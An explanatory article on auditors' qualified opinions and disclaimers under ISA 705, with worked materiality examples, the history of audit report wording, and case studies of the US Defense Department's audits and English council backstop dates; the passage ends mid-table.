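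When evidence is missing, auditors apply all three conditions to possible errors that nobody has found, which IAASA calls "undetected misstatements, if any". The auditor considers what errors the missing evidence could be hiding, given everything else she has verified, and then how much of the financial statements they could affect.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has total assets of 100 million and a pre-tax profit of 5 million. Its auditor sets materiality at 250,000, or 5% of pre-tax profit, a benchmark that CICPA gives as an example for profitable businesses. In each of three versions of the audit, different evidence is missing.

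| What the auditor cannot verify | Share of total assets | Multiple of materiality | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock recorded at 1.2 million | 1.2% | 4.8 | Qualified |
| Stock recorded at 60 million | 60% | 240 | Disclaimer |
| Anything in the ledger | All of them | No upper limit | Disclaimer |

Stock affects profit through the cost of the goods sold during the year:

cost of sales = opening stock + purchases − closing stock

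If the closing stock is too high by 1 million, cost of sales is too low by 1 million and pre-tax profit is too high by the same amount.

In the first version, the worst overstatement is that none of the 1.2 million of stock exists. Pre-tax profit would fall by 24%, from 5 million to 3.8 million, and assets would fall to 98.8 million. This is far above materiality, so the auditor cannot ignore it. But the possible damage is limited to stock, cost of sales and the tax and equity figures that follow from them. A reader can see which numbers to doubt and roughly by how much, and can rely on the rest. The auditor qualifies the opinion. (Stock could also be understated, but she would need some reason to think that a site recorded at 1.2 million held many times that amount.)

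The 60 million of stock is also a single item, so the choice depends on the second condition. An overstatement of only 8.3% would wipe out the year's profit, and if all the stock were fictitious, the company would have 40 million in assets and a loss of 55 million. An opinion that the accounts were fair except for the stock would leave readers without a usable profit figure or a reliable value for most of the assets, so the auditor disclaims. If she could verify 59 million of the stock by other means, only 1 million would remain in doubt and a qualified opinion would be enough.

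A company's accountants build its financial statements from the ledger, the record of all its transactions. If a fire destroys the ledger and nobody can reconstruct it, the auditor may still be able to confirm the bank balance with the bank, but she cannot tell whether the company has recorded all its sales or all its debts. An unrecorded debt could be any size, so the recorded amounts don't limit the possible error. Because the gap is not confined to specific items, she disclaims an opinion without needing to calculate a percentage.

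### The standard's three samples of missing evidence

IAASA's Illustrations 3, 4 and 5 are complete sample reports for companies whose auditors could not get enough evidence.

In Illustration 3, a group has bought a stake in a foreign associate during the year. The auditor cannot see the associate's financial information or speak to its management or auditors, so cannot confirm the value of the investment or the group's share of the associate's profit. IAASA treats the possible effects as material but not pervasive, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion.

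The obstacle in Illustration 4 is almost the same. The group has invested in a joint venture, a business it controls together with others, and the auditor has no access to the venture's management, its auditors or their working papers. But this investment represents more than 90% of the group's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes), so the auditor disclaims an opinion even though the doubt comes from a single investment. She explains in the report that she could not determine whether the group needed to adjust its share of the venture's assets, liabilities, income and expenses, or its figures for cash flow and changes in equity.

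The auditors in the two samples met much the same refusal but gave different opinions because the investments differed in relative size, so the opinion does not depend on how the evidence went missing.

Whether auditors measure an item against total assets or net assets can also matter. Net assets are total assets minus debts, so a company with assets of 100 million and debts of 90 million has net assets of 10 million. A joint venture carried at 9.5 million would be 95% of the company's net assets but 9.5% of its total assets. CICPA's 60% and 80% examples use total assets. IAASA uses net assets in Illustration 4 but does not say that auditors always should, and the definition refers only to a proportion of "the financial statements".

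Illustration 5 describes two gaps in the auditor's evidence and gives no percentages. The company appointed its auditor after the year-end, so she missed the stock counts at the beginning and end of the year and could not establish the quantities in any other way. In September the company also introduced a new computer system for customers' debts, which produced numerous errors. Management was still correcting them when she signed her report, so she could not verify what customers owed.

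Errors in opening or closing stock change the cost of sales, and errors in customers' debts may mean that sales are wrong. Together, the two gaps put both profit figures in doubt, along with two items on the balance sheet, so the auditor disclaims an opinion. IAASA does not say whether either gap would have justified a disclaimer by itself. An auditor with several gaps has to consider their combined effect, and cannot issue a qualified opinion merely because each gap looks limited on its own.

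### A disclaimer without missing evidence

Paragraph 10 provides for a disclaimer that does not fit the table. In "extremely rare circumstances", the auditor may have sufficient appropriate evidence about each of several uncertainties but still be unable to form an opinion on the accounts as a whole, because the uncertainties might interact and have a cumulative effect.

CICPA describes a company that has lost money for years and owes more than it owns. It has defaulted on many debts and faces lawsuits over them. Courts have frozen several of its bank accounts and seized many of its assets, and its main business has stopped. Management has rescue plans, but nobody knows whether it can carry them out. The auditor can document each of these problems but cannot judge whether the company was right to prepare its accounts as a going concern. If it was not, the basis for valuing many of its assets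 and debts would be wrong.

A simplified calculation shows why good evidence on each uncertainty may not be enough. Suppose the company will survive only if it settles a lawsuit, sells a factory and renews a loan, and the evidence supports a 70% chance of each. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them happen is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%

The three outcomes may well not be independent. The bank might renew the loan whenever the company settles the lawsuit, and the settlement might release the factory for sale. With the same three individual estimates, the chance of survival is 70% if all three always succeed or fail together, but it could be as low as 10% if success in one tends to prevent success in another, for example because selling the factory removes the bank's security. The auditor would need evidence about how the outcomes depend on each other,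 and that evidence may not exist.

Auditors disclaim an opinion only in the rare cases where they cannot reach any overall view. Several problems at a company are not enough on their own. CICPA notes that when there is serious doubt about whether a company can continue as a going concern, and the company has explained this properly, auditors normally respond by adding a separate section to the audit report headed "material uncertainty related to going concern".

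### How consistently auditors make these judgements

Most of the evidence concerns materiality, which auditors judge before pervasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis Of Empirical Materiality Studies* (Vance, 2011) combined 42 American studies covering 14,033 decisions by 6,762 people. Some studies gave participants questionnaires or invented cases, while others inferred the materiality threshold from published accounts and auditors' working papers. Vance converted the results to a percentage of net income.

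The thresholds ranged from 0.44% to 54.64%, with a mean of 8.52%. Auditors averaged 9.18%, while managers, controllers and board members averaged 7%. If the invented company above had a net income of 4 million after tax, its materiality threshold would be about 367,000 using the auditors' average, about 18,000 using the lowest threshold and about 2.2 million using the highest. At the highest, the unverified stock of 1.2 million would not be material, and the auditor would not modify the opinion.

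That range exaggerates how much auditors disagree about the same facts, because the studies covered different people and different accounting problems. The average threshold was 4.32% for bribes and more than three times as high for leases, which is a reasonable difference. The average also varied by method, from 7.52% in experiments to 11.76% in studies of real documents. Vance suggests that participants in experiments may give the answers they think researchers want, without the pressure a real client can apply.

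*Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) used better data, the actual materiality amounts that the eight largest American audit firms reported to the US audit regulator for 2,150 clients between 2005 and 2015. The amounts varied substantially around the familiar 5% of pre-tax income. But income, revenue and total assets together explained about 90% of the variation in dollar amounts, so auditors were not choosing at random.

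The 90% figure does not show that two auditors of the same company would set similar materiality amounts. Large companies have much higher materiality amounts than small ones, so measures of size would explain most of the variation even if two auditors of the same company often disagreed widely. Choudhary and colleagues also found that auditors who set materiality towards the high end of the normal range worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients more often had to restate their accounts. The regulator had picked these audits for inspection partly because it expected problems, and the researchers could not entirely rule out that other audits differ.

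Neither study tested how auditors decide whether an effect is pervasive. Morris and colleagues came somewhat closer by studying an actual reporting decision, namely when to mention in an opinion that a company has changed its accounting method. Agreement among auditors varied between the eight large firms of the time and was higher at those with more structured audit methods. Detailed internal guidance may therefore make opinions more consistent, but a correlation across eight firms is modest evidence. Deciding whether to report a known change is also easier than judging how far an unknown error extends.

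Morgan tells exam candidates that the choice between "material" and "material and pervasive" is "entirely the auditor's judgement". A fair objection is that two careful auditors could then give different opinions on the same accounts. Suppose the invented company's auditor could not verify 8 million of stock. The definition would support an auditor who qualified the opinion because the stock is only 8% of total assets, and also one who disclaimed because it is 160% of the profit, so the company could really have made a loss of 3 million.

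IAASA also says in paragraph 13, on limits imposed by management, that the auditor must go beyond a qualified opinion when it "would be inadequate to communicate the gravity of the situation". This explains why a qualified opinion is sometimes not enough, but gives auditors little help in deciding when that is the case.

Auditors may also have a reason to prefer the milder opinion. In *Audit opinion*, a discussion on an accountancy exam forum, a tutor tells a student that auditors are generally reluctant to call a problem pervasive because shareholders are then left with useless accounts. This is one tutor's impression, not a research finding, but CICPA finds it necessary to state that auditors may not give a qualified opinion in place of a disclaimer. Deloitte's opinion on Adani Ports shows how hard the boundary can be to check from outside. The firm qualified its opinion even though it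 said that the three sets of dealings "or any other transactions" might require changes, which sounds wider than a gap confined to specific items.

A fixed percentage cutoff would make opinions more predictable, but someone would have to choose what it was a percentage of, and it wouldn't help with a lost ledger or a missing disclosure. An auditor can instead publish the reasoning behind an opinion. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on the EU budget* (2025) estimates that errors affected 3.6% of the EU's 2024 budget spending, above the 2% materiality threshold. More than two thirds of the audited spending carried a material risk of error, so the court called the error pervasive and gave an adverse opinion, although it found the remaining third free of material error. It gave a qualified opinion on the EU's separate pandemic recovery fund, where it found problems with a financial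 impact in 12 of the 395 milestones and targets it examined.

The court had found errors and could estimate their extent from a sample. An auditor with missing evidence has no such estimate, but she could still tell readers what share of the accounts the gap affects and why she considers that share contained or pervasive. ISA 705 requires her to describe the gap and the reasons for it, but not to explain why she chose a qualified opinion over a disclaimer, or the reverse.

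## How a modified opinion must be worded

Auditors have little freedom in how they word a modified opinion. ISA 705 prescribes the headings and the central phrase, requires some explanations and prohibits others. Most of these rules prevent a particular misreading. Several grew out of arguments among American accountants in the decade after a large fraud was discovered in 1938.

In IAASA's edition, missing evidence changes the report as follows.

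| Part of the report | Unmodified opinion | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heading | "Opinion" | "Qualified Opinion" | "Disclaimer of Opinion" |
| What the auditor did | Audited the statements | Audited the statements | "Was engaged to audit" the statements |
| Conclusion | The statements present fairly the company's position | They do, "except for the possible effects of" a stated matter | The auditor does not express an opinion |
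| Second heading | "Basis for Opinion" | "Basis for Qualified Opinion" | "Basis for Disclaimer of Opinion" |
| Evidence | Enough for the opinion | Enough for the qualified opinion | Not enough for any opinion |

### The headings and the reasons

Audit reports look so alike that a reader who saw the usual heading, "Opinion", might not read the paragraph under it. A different heading shows at a glance that the auditor has modified the opinion, and how.

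The "Basis for" section must describe the problem and, if evidence is missing, explain why the auditor could not get it. Readers need the reason because a warehouse that management kept locked casts doubt on management, whereas a fire does not. An auditor who has found an error must also state its financial effects where practicable. If evidence is missing, the auditor has no known error to measure but can still show how large the doubtful item is. For example, the sample report in *AS 3105*, the equivalent standard from the US audit regulator (PCAOB), has blanks for the recorded value of an unverified foreign investment and for the earnings from it.

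The auditor must write this explanation. The PCAOB does not accept a note in the company's accounts as a substitute, because describing the scope of the audit is the auditor's responsibility. Under IAASA's rules, directors see the proposed wording in advance, so they can dispute the facts or produce the missing evidence, which may make the modification unnecessary.

In a qualified report, the auditor also states that the evidence is sufficient and appropriate for "our qualified opinion", even though she has just explained that some of it is missing. The two statements are consistent because the qualified opinion covers only what is outside the exception, and she has enough evidence for that.

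### "Except for the possible effects of"

An auditor who has found a material but contained error writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" that error. If evidence is missing, she must write "except for the possible effects of" the matter, because the figure may turn out to be correct. Without the word "possible", readers would think she had found a mistake.

Readers could also wrongly assume that a scope limitation concerns only the audit and not the accounts. Suppose a company reports a pre-tax profit of 5 million and holds 1.2 million of stock that the auditor could not verify. If she wrote that the accounts were fair "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit", a lender might take this as a remark about her timetable and keep relying on the 5 million. The PCAOB rejects almost exactly this wording because it bases the exception on the restriction rather than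 on its possible effect on the accounts. The required phrase makes clear that the figures are in doubt, so the lender can work out that profit might be only 3.8 million.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to use the word "except" or "exception", and prohibits them from saying that the accounts are fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1". The notes are already part of the accounts, so a reader could not tell whether the auditor was objecting to something or recommending that they read the note.

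### Why auditors may not write "subject to"

Both standards prohibit "subject to" in a qualified opinion because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough. A 1940 report shows the problem. Withey, a New York accountant, removed the names and sent it to the American Institute of Accountants, the national professional body, to ask whether it was acceptable practice (Withey, 1941).

The company had total assets of $1.07 million, including about $500,000 of inventory. On the company's instructions, the auditors had not written to its customers or creditors and had not attended the inventory count. They still concluded that the balance sheet presented the company's position fairly, "subject to the exception" they had described.

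Readers could take this to mean either that the auditors had checked the stock in some other way and were mentioning the omission for completeness, or that nobody independent had checked nearly half of the company's assets. In his reply to Withey, the chairman of the Institute's auditing committee presumed that the firm had satisfied itself by other, less extensive means. But he conceded that one might ask why auditors should make an exception if they were satisfied, or give the opinion at all if they were not.

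The Institute's own guidance had added to the confusion. It required a "clear-cut exception" whenever auditors omitted practicable and reasonable checks on stock or customers' debts, and the chairman acknowledged that this had perhaps gone too far. Under ISA 705, auditors who satisfied themselves through alternative procedures would give an unmodified opinion. Otherwise they would probably withdraw or disclaim an opinion, because management had limited their checks on almost half of the assets.

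American auditors also used "subject to" for uncertain future events, such as an undecided lawsuit. The opinion then counted as qualified even if the accounts were correct and no evidence was missing. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, the Institute's later name) ended this use in *Reports on audited financial statements* (1988), better known as Statement on Auditing Standards 58. Auditors still had to discuss a material uncertainty, but in a separate paragraph after the opinion. The change applied to reports issued from 1 January 1989, according to PCAOB.

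The new form seems to have affected what some auditors disclosed. *SAS 58, audit firm size, and the incidence of uncertainties*, a study co-written by George Klersey, found that small audit firms mentioned uncertainties more often after the change, while large firms did not. Small firms may have found a neutral paragraph easier to defend to a client than a qualified opinion, though the pattern alone does not show why they changed.

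An amendment published in *Statements on Auditing Standards* (1995) removed the requirement for the separate paragraph, effective 29 February 1996. The draft of that amendment, in the AICPA's *Exposure Drafts, Comment Letters, and Statements of Position*, stressed that auditors could still add a paragraph to emphasise a matter and could disclaim an opinion because of uncertainties.

### Emphasis of matter paragraphs and key audit matters

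Auditors now have two ways to draw attention to something without modifying the opinion. One is an *emphasis of matter* paragraph, which points readers to something the accounts already disclose properly and that the auditor considers fundamental to understanding them.

*Auditor Reporting COVID 19 Considerations* (2020), published by the Center for Audit Quality, an American body that represents auditors of public companies, describes a company whose survival the pandemic has put in doubt. The notes to the company's accounts describe the danger adequately. The auditor concludes that management's plans reduce the risk, but adds a paragraph directing readers to the note because she thinks it so important. She does not modify her opinion, because she has the evidence she needs and agrees with the accounts. If the company had left out the note, she would have to modify it.

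*Key audit matters* are the matters the auditor judges most significant in that year's audit. The IAASB introduced them in January 2015 for companies listed on a stock exchange. IAASB's *Auditor Reporting* (2015) explains that readers valued the auditor's opinion but wanted more information specific to the company. According to FM magazine's *New IAASB standard changes auditor’s reporting model* (2015), the auditor must say how she dealt with each matter.

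An auditor might report a bank's estimate of its losses on bad loans as a key audit matter if the estimate depends on unemployment forecasts. She would describe how she tested the bank's model and compared earlier estimates with actual losses. The estimate is difficult to audit, but she has obtained enough evidence. If the bank refused to show her the loan files and she had no other way to test the loans, she could not report the refusal as a key audit matter instead of modifying her opinion.

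A qualified report can also contain key audit matters. IAASA's sample introduces them as additional to the matter in the "Basis for Qualified Opinion" section, so that readers do not mistake an unresolved problem for one the auditor has dealt with.

### When auditors could say nothing

An auditor who lacked enough evidence for an opinion could once omit the opinion. American accountants debated this practice after the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

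In a confidential letter to its members, the American Institute of Accountants (1939) summarised testimony from public hearings about McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. The company had apparently overstated its assets at the end of 1937 by about $19 million, by including $10 million of stock and $9 million of customers' debts that did not exist. The fictitious assets made up more than 20% of its stated assets, according to *Case 1* by Henselmann and Hofmann. The president and three of his brothers allegedly ran the scheme under assumed names, using forged invoices and sham trading companies.

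The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They discussed writing to the customers, but the president asked them not to, and the accounts looked so healthy that they thought it unnecessary. Writing might not have exposed the fraud, because the conspirators were already forging letters in which five supposed Canadian suppliers confirmed that they held the stock.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, held hearings and published conclusions, which its *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarises. The SEC's lawyers asked whether auditors should disclose in their reports any departures from a standard examination. Werntz (1939), an SEC official, said in a September 1939 speech that the SEC had so far mostly relied on the profession's own standards for how much work an audit required.

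The profession revised those standards in October 1939. The first statement in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) made it generally accepted procedure to attend stock counts and write to customers wherever this was practicable and reasonable. It also prohibited auditors from giving a favourable opinion if they had done less work than they thought necessary.

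A second statement, in December 1939, applied this prohibition to a company whose auditors wanted to examine only the head office. Stock made up 27.5% of total assets. The branches held about 60% of it and over 90% of customers' debts, and about 90% of sales originated there. The auditors proposed to rely on the company's internal auditors for the branches and to give a qualified opinion that stated the limits of their own work. The American Institute of Accountants had heard that the company was well managed and that nothing cast doubt on the branch reports, but it still decided that the gaps in the examination were too large for any opinion on the accounts as a whole.

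The 1939 rules required these auditors to limit their report to their findings and, "if appropriate", their reasons for omitting an opinion. A report could therefore describe pages of work without telling readers that the auditor had no opinion.

In 1947 the American Institute of Accountants proposed, in Statement on Auditing Procedure 23, to end the practice of issuing accounts without making clear whether the accountant was giving an opinion on them. The statement described accounts that went out on an accountant's stationery with no comment, or with only the words "for management purposes only". A reader could not tell whether the accountant was completely satisfied or was declining to give any opinion. Other reports described the audit procedures without saying whether they were enough to support an opinion. Accountants could not control who later saw the accounts, and outsiders might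 trust them merely because they carried an accountant's name.

Many accountants resisted. Carey (1949) circulated a committee report explaining that some members feared they would have to write a long explanation every time they typed up a client's unaudited accounts. Others wondered whether they could still issue detailed or qualified reports. The Institute postponed its vote and revised the text, and members adopted it in November 1949.

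The new rule gave an accountant whose name appeared with financial statements three choices: an unqualified opinion, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. For accounts prepared without an audit, a prominent warning on each page was enough. An accountant who disclaimed had to give the reasons, and could not merely list the omitted procedures. The revised statement placed the responsibility for judging their importance on the accountant, "not upon the reader of his report". A reader told that nobody had counted the stock at three branches, for example, would not know whether the gap was minor or serious.

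According to the federal text reproduced by CustomsMobile, American securities rules still require accountants to list any procedures they considered necessary but omitted, and explain why they omitted them, as well as state their opinion clearly.

The 1949 rule let accountants word a disclaimer however they chose, as long as they clearly withheld an opinion and explained why. ISA 705 now prescribes the main statements, so readers who have seen one disclaimer can recognise others.

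### What a disclaimer leaves out

An auditor who disclaims an opinion because evidence is missing must write that she "was engaged to audit" the accounts, even if she spent months on them. "We have audited" would imply that she finished the audit.

The PCAOB also tells auditors not to list the procedures they performed, because the list might "overshadow the disclaimer". A long description of bank letters and sampled invoices could persuade readers that the work had established something. The 21,000 hours at McKesson & Robbins show why readers shouldn't judge an audit by the amount of work done. IAASA likewise shortens the usual description of the auditor's responsibilities to a few statements, one of which repeats that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence.

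A report that disclaims an opinion also normally omits key audit matters, except the matter that caused the disclaimer. Suppose an auditor disclaims because a company has lost its ledger, then describes in detail how she tested the value of its buildings. Readers might conclude that they can rely on the figure for the buildings, which IAASA considers inconsistent with having no opinion on the accounts as a whole. For the same reason, the report normally omits the section on whether the rest of the annual report agrees with the accounts.

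Local law can override both omissions. In Ireland, auditors of public interest entities must still report certain key audit matters, and company auditors must still report on the directors' report. Irish readers may therefore see the kind of detail that the international rule excludes as potentially misleading.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still report other known problems. In CICPA's example, a company withheld records and also misstated an investment, so the auditor must describe the misstatement and its effects in the "Basis for Disclaimer of Opinion" section. Otherwise readers would assume that the missing evidence was the only problem, and a company with a known error might welcome a disclaimer that concealed it. PCAOB adds that auditors may not disclaim merely because they believe the accounts are materially wrong, since they have then reached a conclusion and must state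 it.

### Favourable opinions on part of the accounts

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may still have good evidence about one item, such as cash. IAASA does not let her include an unmodified opinion on that item, or on a single statement such as the balance sheet, in the same report. The same rule applies when she gives an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole.

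American auditors could once give such *piecemeal opinions*. The American Institute of Accountants' *Piecemeal opinions* (1971) includes a sample report in which the auditor disclaims an opinion because of doubtful development costs and a lawsuit. In the next sentence, the auditor gives a favourable opinion on eleven items, including cash, stock, long-term debt and sales. Someone reading quickly could easily take the list as approval of most of the accounts.

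The 1971 statement was meant to limit this danger. It barred an auditor who could not value the stock from approving "accounts other than inventories", because the value of stock also affects cost of sales, tax and net earnings. Each approved item also needed more audit work than usual, because an error of 100,000 may be immaterial to a company with a profit of 5 million but matters in an opinion on a cash balance of 400,000. If the client had restricted the audit, the statement allowed a piecemeal opinion only in reports for management or for the buyer and seller of a business, because these readers would understand the restriction.

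One committee member, Gustav Gomprecht, wanted to abolish piecemeal opinions. The current PCAOB standard prohibits them, on the grounds that they tend to overshadow or contradict the main conclusion.

The ban has a drawback, because a lender may want to know that the cash exists. The lender can still get that assurance from a separate engagement. ISA 805, to which IAASA refers, covers audits of a single statement or item. A deliberately narrow engagement is not a scope limitation either. Under PCAOB's rules, an auditor hired to report only on the balance sheet can give an unmodified opinion on it if she has full access to the underlying information.

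Paragraph A16 of ISA 705 gives two examples of opinions that an auditor can combine without contradiction. In one example, she can give an unmodified opinion on the accounts under one set of accounting rules and an adverse opinion on the same accounts under another, because she is answering two different questions.

In the other, the auditor disclaims an opinion on the year's results and cash flows but gives an unmodified opinion on the company's financial position. This can happen when she arrives too late for the stock count at the start of the year but attends the one at the end. Suppose the opening stock was 1 million too high. The previous year's pre-tax profit was then 1 million too high, and this year's is 1 million too low because the company has charged the non-existent stock to cost of sales. The errors cancel out over the two years, so the year-end balance sheet can be correct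 even though the auditor has no reliable figure for this year's profit. IAASA does not treat this as a disclaimer on the financial statements as a whole.

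## What follows a qualified opinion or a disclaimer

ISA 705 governs what an auditor writes, but the consequences for the audited organisation depend on how others respond. A market regulator may refuse the accounts, a bank may treat a loan as in default, and investors may sell their shares. But a legislature may keep funding an organisation that receives a disclaimer every year for nearly a decade.

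### American listed companies

An American listed company must file audited accounts with the SEC every year. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a guide to how the regulator's staff apply its rules, Article 2 of Regulation S-X requires a clear opinion on those accounts. A disclaimer "for any reason" does not meet this requirement, and neither does an adverse opinion. If the auditor qualifies the opinion because evidence is missing, the staff conclude that the company has not had the audit the rules require.

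The PCAOB nevertheless tells auditors how to word a scope-qualified opinion and provides a sample. Its standard keeps auditors from claiming more than they know, while the SEC's rules determine whether investors should have to accept less than a full opinion. For example, PCAOB standards allow an auditor to disclaim an opinion because a company may not survive, but the SEC's staff will not accept that report. They will accept a favourable opinion with a paragraph about "substantial doubt" if the company also describes a viable plan for lasting at least 12 months from the date of the accounts.

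Disclosing an exception does not make a company's accounts acceptable. When a company departs from accounting rules, SEC staff presume that its accounts are inaccurate or misleading, even if a note or the auditor's report explains the departure. The wording of Regulation S-X could suggest otherwise, since the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, requires accountants to state any exception clearly and, as far as practicable, to give its effect on the accounts.

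If a company files an unacceptable audit report, SEC staff treat the whole filing as late. According to the SEC, this can affect the company's use of Form S-3, a short form for registering new securities, and Form S-8, which covers shares for employees. It can also affect whether investors may use certain exemptions to resell shares. In rare cases the staff accept a qualified report, but the company must obtain a waiver before filing.

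An auditor who misses the stock count must satisfy herself about the stock in some other way, and her report must not imply a qualification. If she cannot, in practice the company must either find more evidence or file late. Audit Analytics' *Review Notes* describes a company that filed its annual report for the year to September 2016 before its auditor had finished. The company acknowledged that SEC staff considered such a report deficient, and later filed the audit opinion in an amendment.

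A company has little to gain by restricting an audit in the hope of a qualified opinion. When a client imposes a significant restriction, the PCAOB expects the auditor to disclaim an opinion in most cases, and an American listed company cannot file a disclaimer. ISA 705 requires the auditor to withdraw if the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive and she is free to do so.

Lenders and stock exchanges can also impose penalties. Audit Analytics noted that when the drug company Valeant was late with its accounts in 2016, anything but a clean opinion could have put it in default on substantial loans. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported in May 2005 that Nasdaq had threatened to delist a company over a "disclaimed opinion". The disclaimers Compliance Week collected that year concerned companies' internal controls rather than their accounts. Auditors of larger listed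 companies report on the two separately.

For these companies, the SEC in effect accepts only one of the auditor's four opinions, so managers have a strong reason to produce the evidence. The drawback is that a company's ability to file now depends on whether the auditor considers a gap material at all. Under ISA 705, an auditor who thinks that 1.2 million of unverified stock is barely material would write a qualified opinion that leaves most of the accounts usable. An American auditor who reached the same view would block the filing, so she may face more pressure to decide that the evidence is good enough or the amount too small to matter. Vance found that auditors' materiality thresholds vary widely, which leaves room for that pressure to influence the decision.

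### Nine disclaimers at the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025; Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026) has never received a clean opinion on its accounts as a whole. Full audits began with the 2018 fiscal year. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) director's testimony to Congress, reports a disclaimer for that year and every year through 2025. The department received its ninth disclaimer on 16 November 2026, for the fiscal year that ended in September.

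News reports usually call a disclaimer a failed audit, as in The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. "Failed" makes a disclaimer sound like an adverse opinion. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* more exactly reports that the auditors could not obtain enough evidence to assess the accounts, and did not find them fraudulent.

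Many parts of the department also prepare their own accounts. In *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), the department's inspector general (DoW OIG) counts 22 unclassified entities with separate audits in 2025. Eleven received clean opinions, one a qualified opinion and nine disclaimers. The other, the Navy Working Capital Fund, received no opinion because it was in the first year of a two-year audit, which gives auditors more time for testing.

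The entities with disclaimers held at least 43% of the department's assets and 64% of its budgetary resources, according to Khan. These shares would easily count as a "substantial proportion" under ISA 705. American government auditors follow their own standards but make much the same distinction. The inspector general describes a qualified opinion as one where the possible misstatement is major but isolated.

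Officials presented the 2026 result as a turning point. Jules Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, told Reuters that 14 of 25 entities had passed and that they held 56% of the department's assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays a Breaking Defense story, reports 12 clean opinions so far and four more that the department expects by February 2027. Two of those four are for intelligence agencies whose reports are classified. Leaving them out would give Hurst's total of 14, though he may have counted differently. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026) confirms that the 56% includes opinions the auditors had not yet issued in November.

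### Why the evidence is missing

The inspector general identified 26 material weaknesses in the department's 2025 accounts. A material weakness is a serious flaw in an organisation's controls that increases the risk of undetected errors. Ten concerned management and the tracking of assets, six concerned computer systems, and ten concerned accounting.

Some of the gaps are basic. The department has not entered some of the F-35 fighter programme's spare parts and equipment in its official property records, and in 2025 it had no figure for their value. It also lacks a complete list of its transactions, so an auditor's sample may miss the unlisted ones.

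Its cash records have a similar problem. Government departments hold their money in accounts at the Treasury, and more than 50 defence agencies and programmes share one appropriation. According to DoW OIG, the department could not support the shared appropriation's opening balance or show that its own records matched the Treasury's. To fix this, the department has to compare the two sets of records across some 149 financial management systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code.

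In August 2024 the inspector general classed 17 weaknesses as "scope-limiting", meaning they prevented auditors from doing enough work to reach a conclusion. By the end of fiscal 2025 the department had resolved one of them, which concerned accounts for foreign military sales and security assistance. It did so by documenting why those accounts did not belong in its financial statements. That treatment may well be correct, but it removed the accounts from the audit, so the auditors did not have to verify the balances.

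These causes lie almost entirely within the audited body, unlike a fire or an auditor's late appointment. Yet management does not seem to be deliberately blocking the audit. The department's leaders say they want a clean opinion, and the evidence is missing because of decades of poor records and incompatible systems. A disclaimer caused by the audited body can therefore reflect incapacity as easily as concealment. Fraud is still a concern, because the same poor records would make theft hard to detect.

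### What the disclaimers have cost the department

Congress has continued to fund the department despite the disclaimers. Congress gave it $1.3 trillion in the 2025 budget, and for 2027 the President has asked for $1.5 trillion, 44% more than in 2026. The SEC responds to a disclaimer by refusing the accounts, which makes it harder for the organisation to raise funds. Congress could hardly do the same without affecting national defence.

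GAO audits the accounts of the whole federal government but has been unable to give an opinion on them since 1997. Khan lists the department's lack of a clean opinion as one of three major obstacles. The department owns about 82% of the government's physical assets.

Congress has also set a deadline of 31 December 2028 for a clean opinion. A House subcommittee grades the armed services on their progress, and gave the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps an F for resolving so few of their weaknesses. Progress has been slow despite this pressure. Auditors issued 2,485 notices of specific problems for 2025, and 1,911 of them, or 77%, repeated earlier notices. They had reissued 622 notices every year since 2018, and the department had set no date for fixing 929.

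The audits have been useful even without an opinion. Between 2019 and 2023, parts of the department reported finding more than $16 billion of assets and inventory that they had not been tracking. In 2019 a senior official reported that the audit had helped the Defense Logistics Agency fill about 59,000 backorders, worth $287 million. These benefits came from searching the warehouses and correcting the records, and nobody would have known where to look from a disclaimer without detailed findings.

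### Getting a clean opinion without fixing the controls

In 2026 the department changed its approach to the audit. Auditors had mainly tested whether its controls worked, so that they could rely on the resulting records. They will now test the largest balances directly, counting inventory at all significant bases and checking individual transactions against documents. The department is also using AI tools to match records and find documents. From fiscal 2027 an outside accounting firm will do the audit under the inspector general's supervision, according to DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*.

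This applies the rule on alternative procedures on a very large scale, and the Marine Corps has shown that it can work. Its auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, and the Corps received clean opinions on its accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 despite several material weaknesses.

The drawback is that the department may obtain the opinion without becoming able to produce reliable figures from day to day. Khan warns that it will give less priority to repairing controls for at least two years, and that a single-minded pursuit of a clean opinion could encourage people to cut corners. The inspector general likewise says that direct testing will not necessarily resolve the weaknesses. A clean opinion would be accurate about the accounts but would not cover the systems behind them. Members of Congress who set the deadline in the hope of better management could easily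 mistake the opinion for evidence that management had improved.

GAO returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 and found no document giving the department's comptroller the power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow financial policies, IBTimes UK reports. The task force in charge of obtaining a clean opinion has no assigned role in leading efforts to manage fraud risk. The department partly agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and rejected the third, on succession planning.

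### English local authorities and the backstop dates

Hundreds of English councils and other local bodies have received disclaimers because their auditors ran out of time. The private firms that audit these bodies had 918 overdue opinions by 30 September 2023, some for accounts several years old. Too few auditors had the right experience, and valuing roads, buildings and pension obligations had become more demanding. Some councils also produced their accounts late or kept poor records.

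To clear the audit backlog, the government introduced the Accounts and Audit (Amendment) Regulations 2024, which set "backstop" dates by which authorities must publish audited accounts, with limited exceptions.

| Financial year | Backstop date |
|---|---|
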